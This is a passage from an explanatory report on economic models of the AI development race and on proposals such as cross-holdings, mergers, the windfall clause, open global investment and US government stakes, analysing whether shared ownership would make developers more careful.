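| 33% | 33% | 0.25 | 6% |

Gan finds that with two labs instead of three, the hurdle is 5.0 per cent and the risk is 53 per cent. Swaps of 13 to 14 per cent among three labs would lower the hurdle as much as removing one lab would.

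Cross-holdings would again do slightly less than swaps. If each of the three companies owned 10 per cent of each of the other two, the hurdle would be about 6.1 per cent, and at 20 per cent it would be about 4.3 per cent. It would approach the common rule only as the holdings approached 50 per cent, at which point the companies would have no outside shareholders.

In the 25 per cent hazard case, a 10 per cent swap lowers the hurdle from 1.7 to about 1.3 per cent a month and the risk from 25 to roughly 18 per cent. A 20 per cent swap lowers the risk to roughly 12 per cent. The contest explains less of the gap here than in the main case, but the proportional benefit is similar because a swap also reduces the second cause, by making owners care about damage to the rivals they hold shares in.

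The largest stakes may be less useful than they appear in the table, because they work by making the race very slow. Takeoff takes over four years longer under the common rule than in the race, and a government worried about foreign competitors might not allow that. Gan calculates that if the labs could delay by at most 12 months, the best common rule would leave a risk of 47 per cent. With that limit, raising stakes above about 16 per cent would not reduce the risk any further.

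The formula also assumes that every lab takes part. Suppose only two of the three swap shares. While all three are level, a 20 per cent swap gives each of the two the same hurdle as holding 10 per cent of both rivals. But the third lab keeps its original hurdle and can try to get ahead. Gan's results for a lab that slows down alone suggest how much this matters. When one lab adopts the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk falls to 57 per cent, a drop 27 per cent as large as the rule would achieve if it bound everyone.

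### Why small stakes do more in Gan's model

The inputs chosen for the two examples happen to give both a starting risk of 75 per cent. A 10 per cent swap lowers that risk by about 3 percentage points in the older model and about 16 in Gan's.

One reason is that the owners have different things at risk in the two models. In the older model, a team's carelessness matters only if the team wins. A swap reduces what its owners would receive from a win, so it weakens their reason to be careful as well as their reason to hurry. In Gan's model, a lab's speed is dangerous whether or not the lab wins, and a catastrophe destroys the owners' shares in all the labs, so the swap weakens their reason to hurry but not their reason to be careful.

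The number of rivals also matters. If there are three labs and owners hold 10 per cent of each rival, they have moved 20 per cent of their wealth out of their own lab. The advantage of winning then falls by 30 per cent, compared with 20 per cent when there are two labs. Overall, the swap lowers the hurdle by 29 per cent in Gan's example, but lowers enmity by only 11 per cent in the older model.

The labs in Gan's model also respond more strongly. In the older model, lowering enmity by 29 per cent would still leave the risk at about 65 per cent, not 59. In Gan's model, the lower hurdle cuts the share of computing power used for capability research from 50 to roughly 15 per cent and lengthens takeoff from 18 to about 25 months. Safety knowledge builds up throughout those extra months, which reduces the danger at every later stage.

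Gan assumes that any lab can cause a catastrophe. This seems closer to the present race, which is a reason to expect small stakes to help more than the older model implies. The size of the benefit is much less certain, because it depends on how quickly delay makes AI safer. Gan sets that rate so that a 12-month pause before takeoff would cut the risk from 75 to 40 per cent, the figure that the AI Futures Project gave for its proposed regulation. If the labs learned nothing about safety during a delay, they would have no reason to slow down, and even equal ownership of every lab would not change their pace.

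## Do other models and experiments support the argument?

In several newer models, developers take more care when winning is worth little more than losing. The size of this effect varies between models, and in some of them shared stakes have side effects that could make the race more dangerous. The closest experiment with human players supports the argument only indirectly, because it did not vary how the players shared the prize.

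### Giving part of the prize away

Bova and colleagues added a windfall clause to Armstrong and colleagues' model. Under such a clause, developers commit to giving away part of any extremely large profits from AI. If the winner gives away a fraction τ of the prize, the developers compete only for the rest.

How well this works depends on how much developers value the causes that receive the money. Bova and colleagues measure this with *donation enmity*, written here as d. At d = 0, a developer values a donation as much as keeping the money, and at d = 1, it values the donation no more than a disaster.

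The winner keeps 1 − τ and gets a value of τ(1 − d) from the donation, which adds up to 1 − τd. It would lose all of this in a disaster. The loser gets the same value from the donation as the winner does, so coming second costs it only (1 − τ)e. Dividing this by the loss from a disaster gives an enmity of

e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

If the developers give away half the prize to causes they value fully, enmity halves. If they see no value in the causes, d is 1 and enmity doesn't change. The clause then makes the developers poorer without making them safer, because they have less to gain by winning but also less to lose in a disaster.

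The same formula covers shareholdings. Suppose the winner pays half of a prize of 100 into a pool (τ = 0.5), which the two groups of owners divide equally (d = 0.5). The winner's owners end up with 75 and the loser's with 25, as if the two groups had swapped a quarter of their shares. In general, swapping a fraction h of shares between two developers has the same effect on incentives as a windfall clause with τ = 2h and d = 0.5.

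This equivalence helps show when a leader would agree to a swap. Bova and colleagues find that if everyone knows everyone's capability, a leader that isn't yet fully safe gains from a suitable clause whenever d is below 1/(1 + s), where s is its safety level without the clause. This is always true at d = 0.5. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.5 and both groups of owners care only about money. Without a swap, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, so its owners expect 50 and the runner-up's owners expect nothing. If the two groups swap a third of their shares, enmity falls to 0.5 and the leader can take full precautions without being overtaken. Its owners then receive 67 and the runner-up's owners receive 33.

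So an equal trade of stakes can benefit even the developer that is ahead, because it no longer has to take risks to stay ahead of the runner-up. But a leader that is already far enough ahead to be fully safe would only lose from the trade.

Bova and colleagues also find that developers have more reason to join when the race is more dangerous. When µ = 2 and e = 0.5, two developers that don't yet know who is ahead would each pledge the whole prize if d were below about 0.4 and the other joined too. More competitors, higher enmity or a lower µ would raise that limit. But the clause works only by lowering enmity, so even a pledge of the whole prize can't remove the risk that remains in the original model when each team knows only its own capability.

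### Dividing a budget between speed and safety

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but slows the firm down. Spreading the same total resources over more firms leads them to put a larger share into speed, which makes AGI more dangerous when it arrives.

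There is also a critical market size, probably meaning the number of firms, above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Below it, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI.

A firm may race to build AGI even if it expects to regret the result, because a rival may build it anyway if the firm drops out. Suppose a safe victory is worth 100 to a firm's owners, doom is worth −200 to them whoever causes it, and the risk of doom is 60 per cent for either firm. Achieving AGI is then worth 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 200 = −80 to the owners. If the rival achieves it, they get −0.6 × 200 = −120. They would prefer that nobody built it, but if somebody is going to, they are 40 better off winning.

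If the owners swap a quarter of their shares, these values become −90 for winning and −110 for losing. This halves the advantage of winning, which should move some resources from speed to safety. The advantage disappears only if the owners swap half. In such a race, a modest stake might make the firms more careful without leading either to stop.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can improve welfare in some circumstances. This gives shared stakes some support, because such stakes bring the incentives of separate firms closer to those of a merged one. They also find that more resources per firm always bring AGI forward, and can raise or lower the risk of doom depending on which side of the critical size the market is on. Buying newly issued shares in a rival is therefore risky, because it gives the rival money to spend on computing power. A swap between existing owners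 avoids this problem because neither company receives new money.

### Rewards for coming second

Economists have long studied contests in which competitors spend resources to win a prize. *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2018) applies this approach to AI. Bova and colleagues describe its model as a bidding contest that leaves out safety. Researchers can use such models to study how hard the contestants compete, but not how much danger this creates.

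In a simple contest, each of two developers wins with a probability equal to its share of their total spending. If first place pays V₁ and second place pays V₂, a developer that spends x against a rival that spends y expects

V₂ + (V₁ − V₂)x/(x + y) − x.

At the equilibrium, another unit of spending raises a developer's expected prize by one unit, and each developer spends (V₁ − V₂)/4, where V₁ is the winner's prize and V₂ is the loser's. Each spends 25 if the winner takes 100 and the loser gets nothing, but 12.5 if the winner takes 75 and the loser 25. Giving the loser a share therefore halves spending in this example, which is consistent with the argument for shared stakes.

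But a second prize also makes the race more attractive to enter. The expected prize is 50 in both cases, so each developer's expected profit rises from 25 to 37.5. A company that had to pay 30 to enter would join only if there were a second prize. An additional competitor usually raises the risk in the original race model, so a second prize open to everyone could undo some of its benefit. A shareholding is safer in this respect because it pays only those who hold it, though a weak developer with a shareholding might still stay in a race it would otherwise have left.

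In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) add the risk of disaster to a contest of this sort. Two firms develop at full speed until they choose to stop for good. The hazard, meaning the risk of disaster at each moment, grows as the more advanced firm's technology improves. It ends when both firms stop. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

In one of their examples, the firms share a prize according to how advanced each is, and the prize grows at a rate β with a firm's own technology. A second parameter, γ, measures how strongly the shares depend on being ahead. When the firms are level, developing a little further raises a firm's profit at a rate of β + γ/2. Only half of γ counts because a firm with half the prize can only take share from the other half. Neither firm continues once the hazard exceeds β + γ/2, provided that each sees at once when the other stops.

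With β = 0.3 and γ = 1, values that Fudenberg and Koh use, the firms can carry on until the hazard reaches 0.8. If the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4, this takes 3.5 units of time, and the chance of disaster along the way is 78 per cent. If the firms always split the prize evenly, γ is 0 and they stop when the hazard reaches 0.3, after 1.0 unit of time and with a 22 per cent chance of disaster.

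An even split removes most of the risk here, but it is a much stronger measure than a minority stake. The firms still don't stop immediately, because more advanced technology is worth more to them even without a rival to beat.

Fudenberg and Koh find that the outcome gets worse if each firm learns only after a delay that the other has stopped. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which both race until disaster strikes. If each firm also thinks it too likely that the other will never stop, this is the only equilibrium. In these cases, a firm might be glad to stop if its rival did too, but it lacks evidence that the rival will. A passive stake doesn't provide that evidence, although it might make a promise to stop more believable.

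### Slowing down together or alone

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the same two economists let firms slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a speed g, and each firm can advance its technology at any speed up to 1. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at a smaller rate β.

Whether the firms hold back depends on how the hazard compares with the profit growth they give up by matching the speed of safety research:

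- If both slow from full speed to g, each gives up growth of (1 − g)(α − β). This is the cost of slowing together.
- If one slows and the other doesn't, it gives up (1 − g)α, because its rival's progress still hurts it. This is the cost of slowing alone.

The hazard here is a single figure summarising a risk that may grow as the race continues. If the hazard is smaller than what the firms lose by slowing together, both do better by racing, and they can't sustain permanent restraint. If it is larger than what a firm loses by slowing alone, a firm with a small lead would gain by holding back for a while even against a rival that always races, so permanent racing by everyone is not an equilibrium. If it falls between these two losses, the firms might settle into either racing or restraint. Both would be better off with restraint, but neither can bring it about alone.

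Although the paper does not cover shareholdings, its formulas show what a swap would do. If a firm's owners hold 1 − h of it and h of its rival, its progress benefits the larger holding at a rate α and hurts the smaller one at a rate β. When the firms are almost level, the owners' total return from the firm's progress is therefore

(1 − h)α − hβ = α − h(α + β).

Shared stakes lower the cost of slowing alone to (1 − g)(α − h(α + β)). They don't change the cost of slowing together, because firms that are level earn the same amount, so their owners get the same income however they divide the shares.

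In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the cost of slowing together is 0.5 and the cost of slowing alone is 1. The hazard is 0.9. A firm with a small lead over a rival that always races earns about 1.5 per cent less if it holds back until the rival catches up than if it races from the start. A swap of about 7 per cent would lower the cost of slowing alone to 0.9, the same as the hazard. A firm with a larger lead would need a larger stake before it held back.

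Small stakes could therefore matter a lot when firms are already close to restraint. But in this example, when the hazard is below 0.5, even owners with half of each firm would prefer both firms to race.

### An experiment with human players

These models assume that people respond to incentives as the equations predict. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested part of that assumption in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and analysed the decisions of 338, who played in pairs.

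Each player took the role of a company in a technological race and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half steps. Unsafe also earned 1.4 more units in the round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied received 50 each.

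The winner could also suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to how often the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. After the first round, players chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time in the 10 per cent group and 56 per cent of the time in both the 60 and 90 per cent groups.

Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to compare the 60 and 90 per cent groups, and found practically no difference. The 10 per cent group, which they added later, differed from each of the others by about a third of a standard deviation. Players' willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task did not predict their choices.

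The clearest pattern was imitation, with the odds of a player choosing Unsafe about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just done so. This fits the idea that carelessness spreads between competitors, but the analysis was exploratory, and the researchers warn that it doesn't isolate cause and effect.

The evidence that falling behind makes players less safe is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a player was ahead was associated with about 26 per cent lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out each player's first choice (p = 0.11). After a player's own Unsafe choice, a larger lead was instead associated with higher odds of choosing Unsafe. Winners also chose Unsafe more often than losers, partly because Unsafe moves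 a player forward faster.

The experiment didn't test shared payoffs. Players divided the prize only if they tied. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas in the models a disaster destroys everyone's profits.

A direct test could use the same race but randomly assign pairs to different splits of the prize, such as 100 and 0, 90 and 10, 75 and 25, or 50 and 50. The total should stay at 100 so that sharing doesn't also make the players richer. A setback should wipe out both players' earnings, and the extra 1.4 units for Unsafe should be removed. Otherwise a player would gain about 13 units over an average game by always choosing Unsafe, even if the prize were split evenly. If sharing the prize had an effect of a third of a standard deviation, each group would need about 140 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, and probably more because partners influence each other.

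Further groups could test a one-way stake, or let one person make the decisions while another holds the shares, as in an owner-level swap.

### Harm to people who own nothing

Even if shared stakes remove all rivalry, the owners still count only their own losses. Suppose the same people own equal parts of two developers. An extra safety test would cost them 10 in delayed profits and lower the chance of a disaster by two percentage points. A disaster would cost the owners 200 and everyone else 1,800.

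The test is worth 0.02 × 200 = 4 to the owners, so they skip it. It is worth 0.02 × 2,000 = 40 to everyone together, four times what it costs the owners. The owners would pay for the test only if a disaster cost them at least 500. More shareholdings between the two developers can't help, because these owners already share everything.

The models have this limit too. Like Gan's common rule, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* does not account for outsiders. It counts only the profits that a disaster would end, and notes that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also considered losses to society. In *Racing to Ruin*, even a firm whose rival never advances keeps developing until the hazard outweighs its own gains.

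The size of the gap depends on who the owners are and what the disaster does. If it would kill everyone, including the owners, they have a strong reason to prevent it, though they may still put little weight on the other deaths. If it would mainly hurt outsiders, the owners' losses could be small. Owners also ignore some of AI's benefits to other people. If the delay in the example cost outsiders 30 because medicines or cheaper services arrived later, the test would cost everyone 40 in total and would no longer be clearly worthwhile.

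## What forms of shared stake have been proposed?

The proposals for AI developers to own shares in each other are very short. One is a phrase and another is a bracketed example. Plans to spread the gains more widely, to charities, foreign investors or the American public, are more detailed, but they mostly do less to narrow the gap between the winning and losing developers.

### Shares in a rival

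Nick Bostrom, a co-author of the original race model, suggested shareholdings between rivals in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He argued that developers can work together more easily if each still stands to gain from a rival's success, and he favoured measures to align their incentives, particularly late in development. His examples include "cross-holdings of stock", joint research ventures and pledges to collaborate. He proposes cross-holdings only in that phrase, without discussing how large they should be, who would arrange them or whether they should carry votes. In a note on the pledges, he adds that a trusted neutral party could monitor each organisation's progress and arbitrate disputes.

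Most of the paper concerns openness, which can also act as a shared stake. If developers are committed to publishing their most advanced work, the losers can use what the winner builds, so they have less reason to put speed before safety. But publishing also helps more developers keep up with the leader, making it harder for the leader to pause. Bostrom gives the example of a safety mechanism that takes another six months to build and test after the rest of the system works. In a close race, a team that stopped to do this might lose its lead to a less careful one. A cross-holding avoids this problem because it shares profits without sharing code.

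Another of Bostrom's notes suggests that small stakes might achieve more than the earlier calculations imply. He points out that if extra wealth matters less to people as they get richer, receiving some share of a future civilisation's resources rather than none could matter far more to them than receiving a large share rather than a small one. He is discussing how widely the benefits of AI might spread, but the same reasoning applies to shareholdings.

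Suppose an owner's satisfaction rises with the square root of wealth. If two groups of owners swap 10 per cent of their shares, each group receives 90 from a prize of 100 if its own company wins and 10 if the other company wins. The square root of 10 is a third of the square root of 90, so enmity (e) falls to 0.67. If every dollar counted equally, the groups would have to swap 25 per cent of their shares to reach the same level. The square-root assumption seems more plausible for individual founders than for investment funds, and it wouldn't apply to anyone who aims to be richer or more powerful than everyone else.

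### Shares in the leader

Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described a different arrangement in *Nearcast based deployment problem analysis* (2022). He imagines a leading company, Magma, that expects to be able to build transformative AI within a year and has six months to two years before anyone else is likely to deploy something similar. He suggests that Magma could reduce the pressure to race by making deals with other AI companies, ranging from limited information-sharing agreements to mergers and acquisitions. He mentions equity only in brackets, where he gives shares in Magma as an example of an incentive for other labs to cooperate.

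In this version, the followers acquire part of the leader late in the race, when it is fairly clear who is ahead. Karnofsky doesn't suggest a size or a price, but the original race model shows why such a deal might appeal to both sides. When all the developers know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the runner-up's enmity. If Magma leads by 0.3 and the runner-up holds no shares in it, Magma chooses a safety level of 0.3. If the runner-up holds 40 per cent of Magma, its enmity falls from 1 to 0.6, and Magma can raise its safety level to 0.5 without being overtaken.

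Magma's owners could even give these shares away without lowering their expected return. Before the gift, they own all of a company that succeeds with probability 0.3, so they expect 30 from a prize of 100. Afterwards, they own 60 per cent of a company that succeeds with probability 0.5, so they still expect 30. The runner-up's owners, who expected nothing before the gift, now expect 20.

This works for any gift up to 70 per cent, the point at which Magma becomes fully safe. If h is the runner-up's holding in Magma and Δ is Magma's lead, Magma's safety level is Δ/(1 − h). Its owners keep a fraction 1 − h of the company, so their expected payoff is Δ times the prize, whatever the size of the gift. If they also fear the disaster itself, the gift makes them better off.

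The calculation assumes that everyone can see how far ahead Magma is and that only one rival is close. If three companies were close behind, Magma would need to give each of them a stake, because any one of them could overtake it.

Karnofsky expects deals to have other benefits, such as freer collaboration and more work on making AI safe. But the information Magma could share might help a careless company build dangerous systems. He suggests Magma share more with companies that take the risks seriously, though he leaves open how it would identify them.

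### What a stake changes in the choice to cooperate

Askell and colleagues describe a simple game that helps show what a stake can and can't do. Two companies each choose to cooperate, by developing AI responsibly, or to defect, by cutting corners. The letters stand for the first company's expected payoffs.

| | Second company is careful | Second company cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| First company is careful | a | b |
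| First company cuts corners | c | d |

If the first company thinks the second will be careful with probability p, it does better by being careful when

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make this more likely:

- *High trust*: each company is more confident that the other will be careful (a higher p).
- *Shared upside*: both gain more when both are careful (a higher a).
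- *Low exposure*: a company loses less by being careful alone (a higher b).
- *Low advantage*: a company gains less by cutting corners alone (a lower c).
- *Shared downside*: both do worse when both cut corners (a lower d).

To see which of these a shareholding affects, suppose developers A and B compete for a prize of 100. A careful winner never causes a disaster, but a winner that has cut corners causes one 30 per cent of the time. If both behave the same way, each wins half the time. If only one cuts corners, it wins 90 per cent of the time. The next table gives the expected payoff to A's owners without a swap and after the two groups of owners trade a third or a half of their shares.

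| Who is careful | Payoff | No swap | A third swapped | Half swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | a | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Only A | b | 10 | 27.7 | 36.5 |
| Only B | c | 63 | 45.3 | 36.5 |
| Neither | d | 35 | 35 | 35 |

The swap changes only b and c, so it reduces exposure and advantage. Without it, A does better by cutting corners whatever B does. If the owners swap a third of their shares, A does better by making the same choice as B. According to the inequality, A should then be careful if it thinks there is more than about a 61 per cent chance that B will be careful. If they swap half, A should be careful whatever B does.

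With these numbers, mutual care becomes stable once the swap passes about 25 per cent, but A still needs some trust in B if the swap is below about 47 per cent. Askell and colleagues argue that companies can build trust by being open about their intentions and actions, and that trust can grow or collapse as each responds to the other. A moderate stake would therefore work better alongside inspections or another way to check what the rival is doing.

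A swap can't change a or d in this example because it only moves money between the two groups of owners. Safety regulation or liability for harm could change them, for example by making it more expensive for both companies to cut corners.

Askell and colleagues also consider a case in which mutual care would create more value overall but leave one company worse off. They note that cooperation becomes more likely if the companies can redistribute the gains. Shares are one way to do that, as in Magma's gift to the runner-up.

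### A promise to stop competing

OpenAI's 2018 Charter went further than a shareholding in one respect, by promising that OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI planned to settle the details case by case, but suggested that a typical trigger would be the other project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

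OpenAI published new principles in April 2026, in Altman's *Our principles*. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles*, reports that they don't mention the promise to step aside, and treats it as abandoned. The closest replacement quoted in *What does AGI mean for OpenAI now?* (The Indian Express, 2026) is a statement that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Omitting the promise from a new document does not formally withdraw it, but a rival would be unwise to rely on it now. OpenAI has since said that commercial competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power.

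OpenAI's promise could have made the end of a race safer by removing a close competitor. Suppose a leader is 0.1 ahead of OpenAI and 0.4 ahead of the next team, all the teams know these gaps, and each has an enmity of 1. The leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.1 while OpenAI is competing, but 0.4 if OpenAI withdraws. Any help from OpenAI would increase the lead further.

But the promise didn't give OpenAI's investors any share in the other project's success. They would have received nothing unless the case-by-case agreement included payment. Such an agreement could have given OpenAI shares in the leading project in exchange for standing down, which would have combined the promise with a stake like the one Karnofsky describes.

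Promising to help whoever is ahead also makes being ahead more valuable. If several developers had made the same promise, each might have hurried to become the one receiving help. The condition that the leader be safety-conscious was supposed to limit this, but OpenAI would have had to judge whether a competitor met it while having a strong commercial reason to decide that the competitor didn't.

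### Merger

A merger gives the owners of two companies the same shared stake as swapping half their shares would, and it also puts both companies under one management. Karnofsky's range of deals extends as far as mergers, and Armstrong and colleagues also recommended them.

A single management can slow both research programmes at once, without having to trust anyone at the other company. It can also combine their researchers and computing power to build a larger lead. Bostrom points out that a coalition with a large lead could accept a safety measure that made its AI much less effective, such as one that made it run a hundred times slower. Two separate companies with passive stakes in each other would mind less if the other overtook them, but they would gain no lead over anyone else.

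This concentration also brings risks. If a merged developer makes a serious mistake, there may be no comparable organisation to notice or correct it. Bostrom also thinks that AI systems from a single developer might be more alike and so fail in the same way. A merged developer has more resources, which Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found would make artificial general intelligence arrive sooner. A merger is also hard to undo, whereas companies could sell a passive stake if it proved harmful.

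Unless every developer joins, the merged company still has rivals. The companies outside might respond by merging too, or by racing harder to catch up.

### The windfall clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) develops a policy under which AI companies would promise to give money away if they earned profits so large that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could explain them. Companies would make the promise before anyone knew who would earn such profits, when the expected cost to each was low. Bostrom had earlier suggested a simpler version in *Superintelligence*, under which profits above a very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year, would go to all of humanity.

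O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate the clause with a payment schedule that works like income tax. The company pays a higher rate on each successive slice of its annual profit, and the size of each slice depends on the world's total economic output.

| Slice of annual profit, as a percentage of world output | Share of that slice given away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
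| Above 10% | 50% |

In a world economy of $100 trillion, a company that made a profit of $500 billion in a year would give away $4 billion. A company that made $2 trillion would give away $209 billion, or about 10 per cent. At $20 trillion, the payment would be about $6.8 trillion, or 34 per cent. The clause would therefore hardly affect a race for ordinary commercial success, even on the scale of today's largest companies.

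The formula from Bova and colleagues can be used to compare donations with shareholdings. If developers value a donated dollar half as much as one they keep, donating 10 per cent of the prize has the same effect on their incentives as a 5 per cent share swap, and donating 34 per cent has the same effect as a 17 per cent swap.

If the developers don't value the causes that receive the money, the clause is just a tax on the winner, and enmity stays the same for owners who care only about money.

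A tax does help if the owners fear the disaster itself. In the earlier example, owners value a disaster at −100 and so have an enmity of 0.5. If the winner gives away half the prize, victory is worth 50 more than defeat and 150 more than a disaster, so enmity falls to 0.33. Swapping a quarter of the shares would also reduce the gap between victory and defeat to 50, but it would lower enmity slightly further, to 0.29, and the owners would keep all the money. Developers that wanted only to slow the race would therefore prefer to swap shares, but the windfall clause is also meant to share the benefits of AI with everyone else.

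### Open global investment

Bostrom returned to ownership in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), a working paper with a much more detailed scheme. He proposes that one or more companies develop artificial general intelligence under government regulation, and that people and institutions worldwide be able to buy shares in them. He thinks the present situation roughly resembles this, since some leading developers are publicly traded and investors can invest indirectly in others.

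In his most detailed example, a company called AGI Corp lists its shares on a US stock exchange. Foreign governments can buy them, including those the United States considers rivals, perhaps up to 20 per cent for any one country. The United States promises not to nationalise the company or impose punitive taxes on it.

AGI Corp's shares all entitle their holders to part of the profits, but carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each, depending on their class. Bostrom suggests that anyone could buy the one-vote shares, while the others might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI. A foreign government could therefore have a large claim on profit and very little influence. If 5 per cent of the shares carried 1,000 votes each and the rest carried one, a country that held 20 per cent of the shares, all of them one-vote shares, would have about 0.4 per cent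 of the votes.

In the version with a single company, governments help AGI Corp build a big lead. They might subsidise it, restrict its competitors' access to advanced chips, and let it buy competitors without interference from antitrust authorities. This is close to a merger, and it would reduce the pressure to race mainly by leaving AGI Corp with fewer serious rivals. In the version with several companies, competition continues much as it does now. Bostrom doesn't choose between the two.

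The version with several companies could still narrow the gap between winning and losing for some owners. Bostrom suggests that investors could hold shares in all the plausible contenders as insurance against one company taking everything. He doesn't claim that this would make the companies more careful. For that, the investors would also need enough influence over the managers to make them go more slowly.

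Bostrom sees more potential in letting rival countries invest. A government that owned part of AGI Corp would have an alternative to racing against the company or sabotaging it. He concedes that this isn't currently enough to make America's rivals give up their own projects, but thinks it might reduce the urgency or scale of those projects.

A simple calculation suggests why the effect might be modest. Suppose a government has its own project and owns 20 per cent of AGI Corp. If the government cares only about a prize worth 100, its enmity falls from 1 to 0.8. But if winning also brings military and political advantages that it values at another 100, it gets 200 if its own project wins and 20 if AGI Corp wins, so its enmity falls only to 0.9. Dividends wouldn't compensate it for losing those advantages, and Bostrom acknowledges that the United States might restrict sales of the best systems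 abroad.

He also compares his scheme with Intelsat, an intergovernmental consortium that built a satellite communications network. Its member countries held shares and had votes roughly in proportion to their investment and use. The Soviet Union and other socialist countries still built a competing network. Governments might also build competitors to an AI project with shared ownership unless they agreed not to.

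Critics of open global investment doubt that governments would keep their promises to investors, particularly once an AI company became central to national security. Bostrom has replied that this objection concerns the model's chances of adoption, not its merits, and that strong demand for American financial assets suggests investors still trust the United States to honour its commitments. In the paper he also suggests unusual safeguards. For example, several foreign governments could each hold a cryptographic key, and AGI Corp's data centres would shut down unless enough of those governments kept sending a signal.

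Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, objects that Bostrom's model would reward the leaders and early investors of AI companies for increasing the risk of a catastrophe. Bostrom replies that society doesn't currently tax people for increasing that risk, and that punishing them financially afterwards for following existing incentives might be a bad idea. He prefers moral praise and blame, though he accepts that higher taxes would be compatible with his model.

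This objection matters for shared stakes in general. If a developer can get shares in its competitors only by becoming a threat to them, the prospect of a stake could encourage new companies to join the race.

### Government stakes

In June 2026, President Trump confirmed that his administration was discussing ways to give the American public a share in AI companies. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the size of the stakes was unclear and the details were still changing. Under one plan, OpenAI would donate shares to an investment fund to share AI profits with Americans. In an earlier policy paper, OpenAI had proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in leading AI developers and in companies that use AI, and could distribute the returns to households. Senator Bernie Sanders had suggested that the government take 50 per cent of companies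 such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

These plans are mainly meant to share the wealth from AI, and Deutscher doesn't report anyone suggesting that they would slow a race. If the government took a half stake in every developer, the winner's private owners would receive 50 instead of 100, and the losers' owners would still receive nothing. This would affect the owners' incentives in the same way as giving half the prize to a cause they didn't value. The smaller prize might make owners who fear a disaster more careful, but not those who care only about money.

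If the government itself held equal stakes in every American developer, it would have no financial reason to care which one won, and it would also have to deal with any harm to people who own no shares. With enough votes, it could tell all the developers to slow down together, which would address a problem that stakes between private owners do not. But the government would also depend on AI profits for the payments to households, which might make it reluctant to accept delays, and it would still want American companies to stay ahead of foreign ones.

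The design of the stakes would matter too. If OpenAI were the only company to donate shares, the government would gain more from OpenAI's success than from Anthropic's, which could bias its regulation of both. A fund that bought newly issued shares, unlike one that received donated shares, might speed up the race.

### How the forms compare

The first three forms in the table could narrow the gap between winning and losing for developers or their owners, although no one has worked out the first two in detail. A promise to assist a rival removes a competitor but pays the loser nothing unless the parties agree otherwise. The windfall clause and government stakes act mainly as taxes on the winner. Open global investment narrows the gap only for investors who spread their money across competitors.

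| Form | Who gains when a rival wins? | Does control move? | Could rival countries take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual cross-holdings | Each developer gains from the other's success | Only if the shares carry votes or board seats | In principle, but governments can block or restrict foreign holdings |
| Followers' shares in the leader | The followers gain if the leader wins, but not the other way round | Only if the shares carry votes or board seats | In principle, with the same restrictions |
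| Merger | The former rivals' owners share one company's profits | Yes, to a single management | Unlikely without an agreement between governments |
| Promise to assist a rival | Nobody at the losing developer, unless the agreement includes payment | The developer that steps aside gives up its competing project | In principle, if each side trusted the other to keep the promise |
| Windfall clause | The recipients of the donations | No | Yes, companies anywhere could sign and people anywhere could benefit |
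| Open global investment, several companies | Investors who hold shares in more than one company | Depends on the class of share | Yes, as investors |
| Open global investment, one company | AGI Corp's shareholders, including any rival states that invest | Yes, if AGI Corp takes over its competitors | Yes, perhaps up to 20 per cent each |
| US government stakes | The American public, if the stakes cover the winner | Depends on the votes attached | Not under the plans discussed in June 2026 |

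## What stakes do AI developers and their investors already hold in rivals?

Several AI developers already own part of a competitor, apparently for commercial reasons rather than to make the race safer. In November 2026, Google owned 13.4 per cent of Anthropic and Amazon owned 14.6 per cent, while Microsoft owned roughly 23 per cent of OpenAI. These holdings all appear to be one-way. The chip maker Nvidia owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, as do at least 95 other investors, many of them venture capital firms.

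### Developers that own part of a developer

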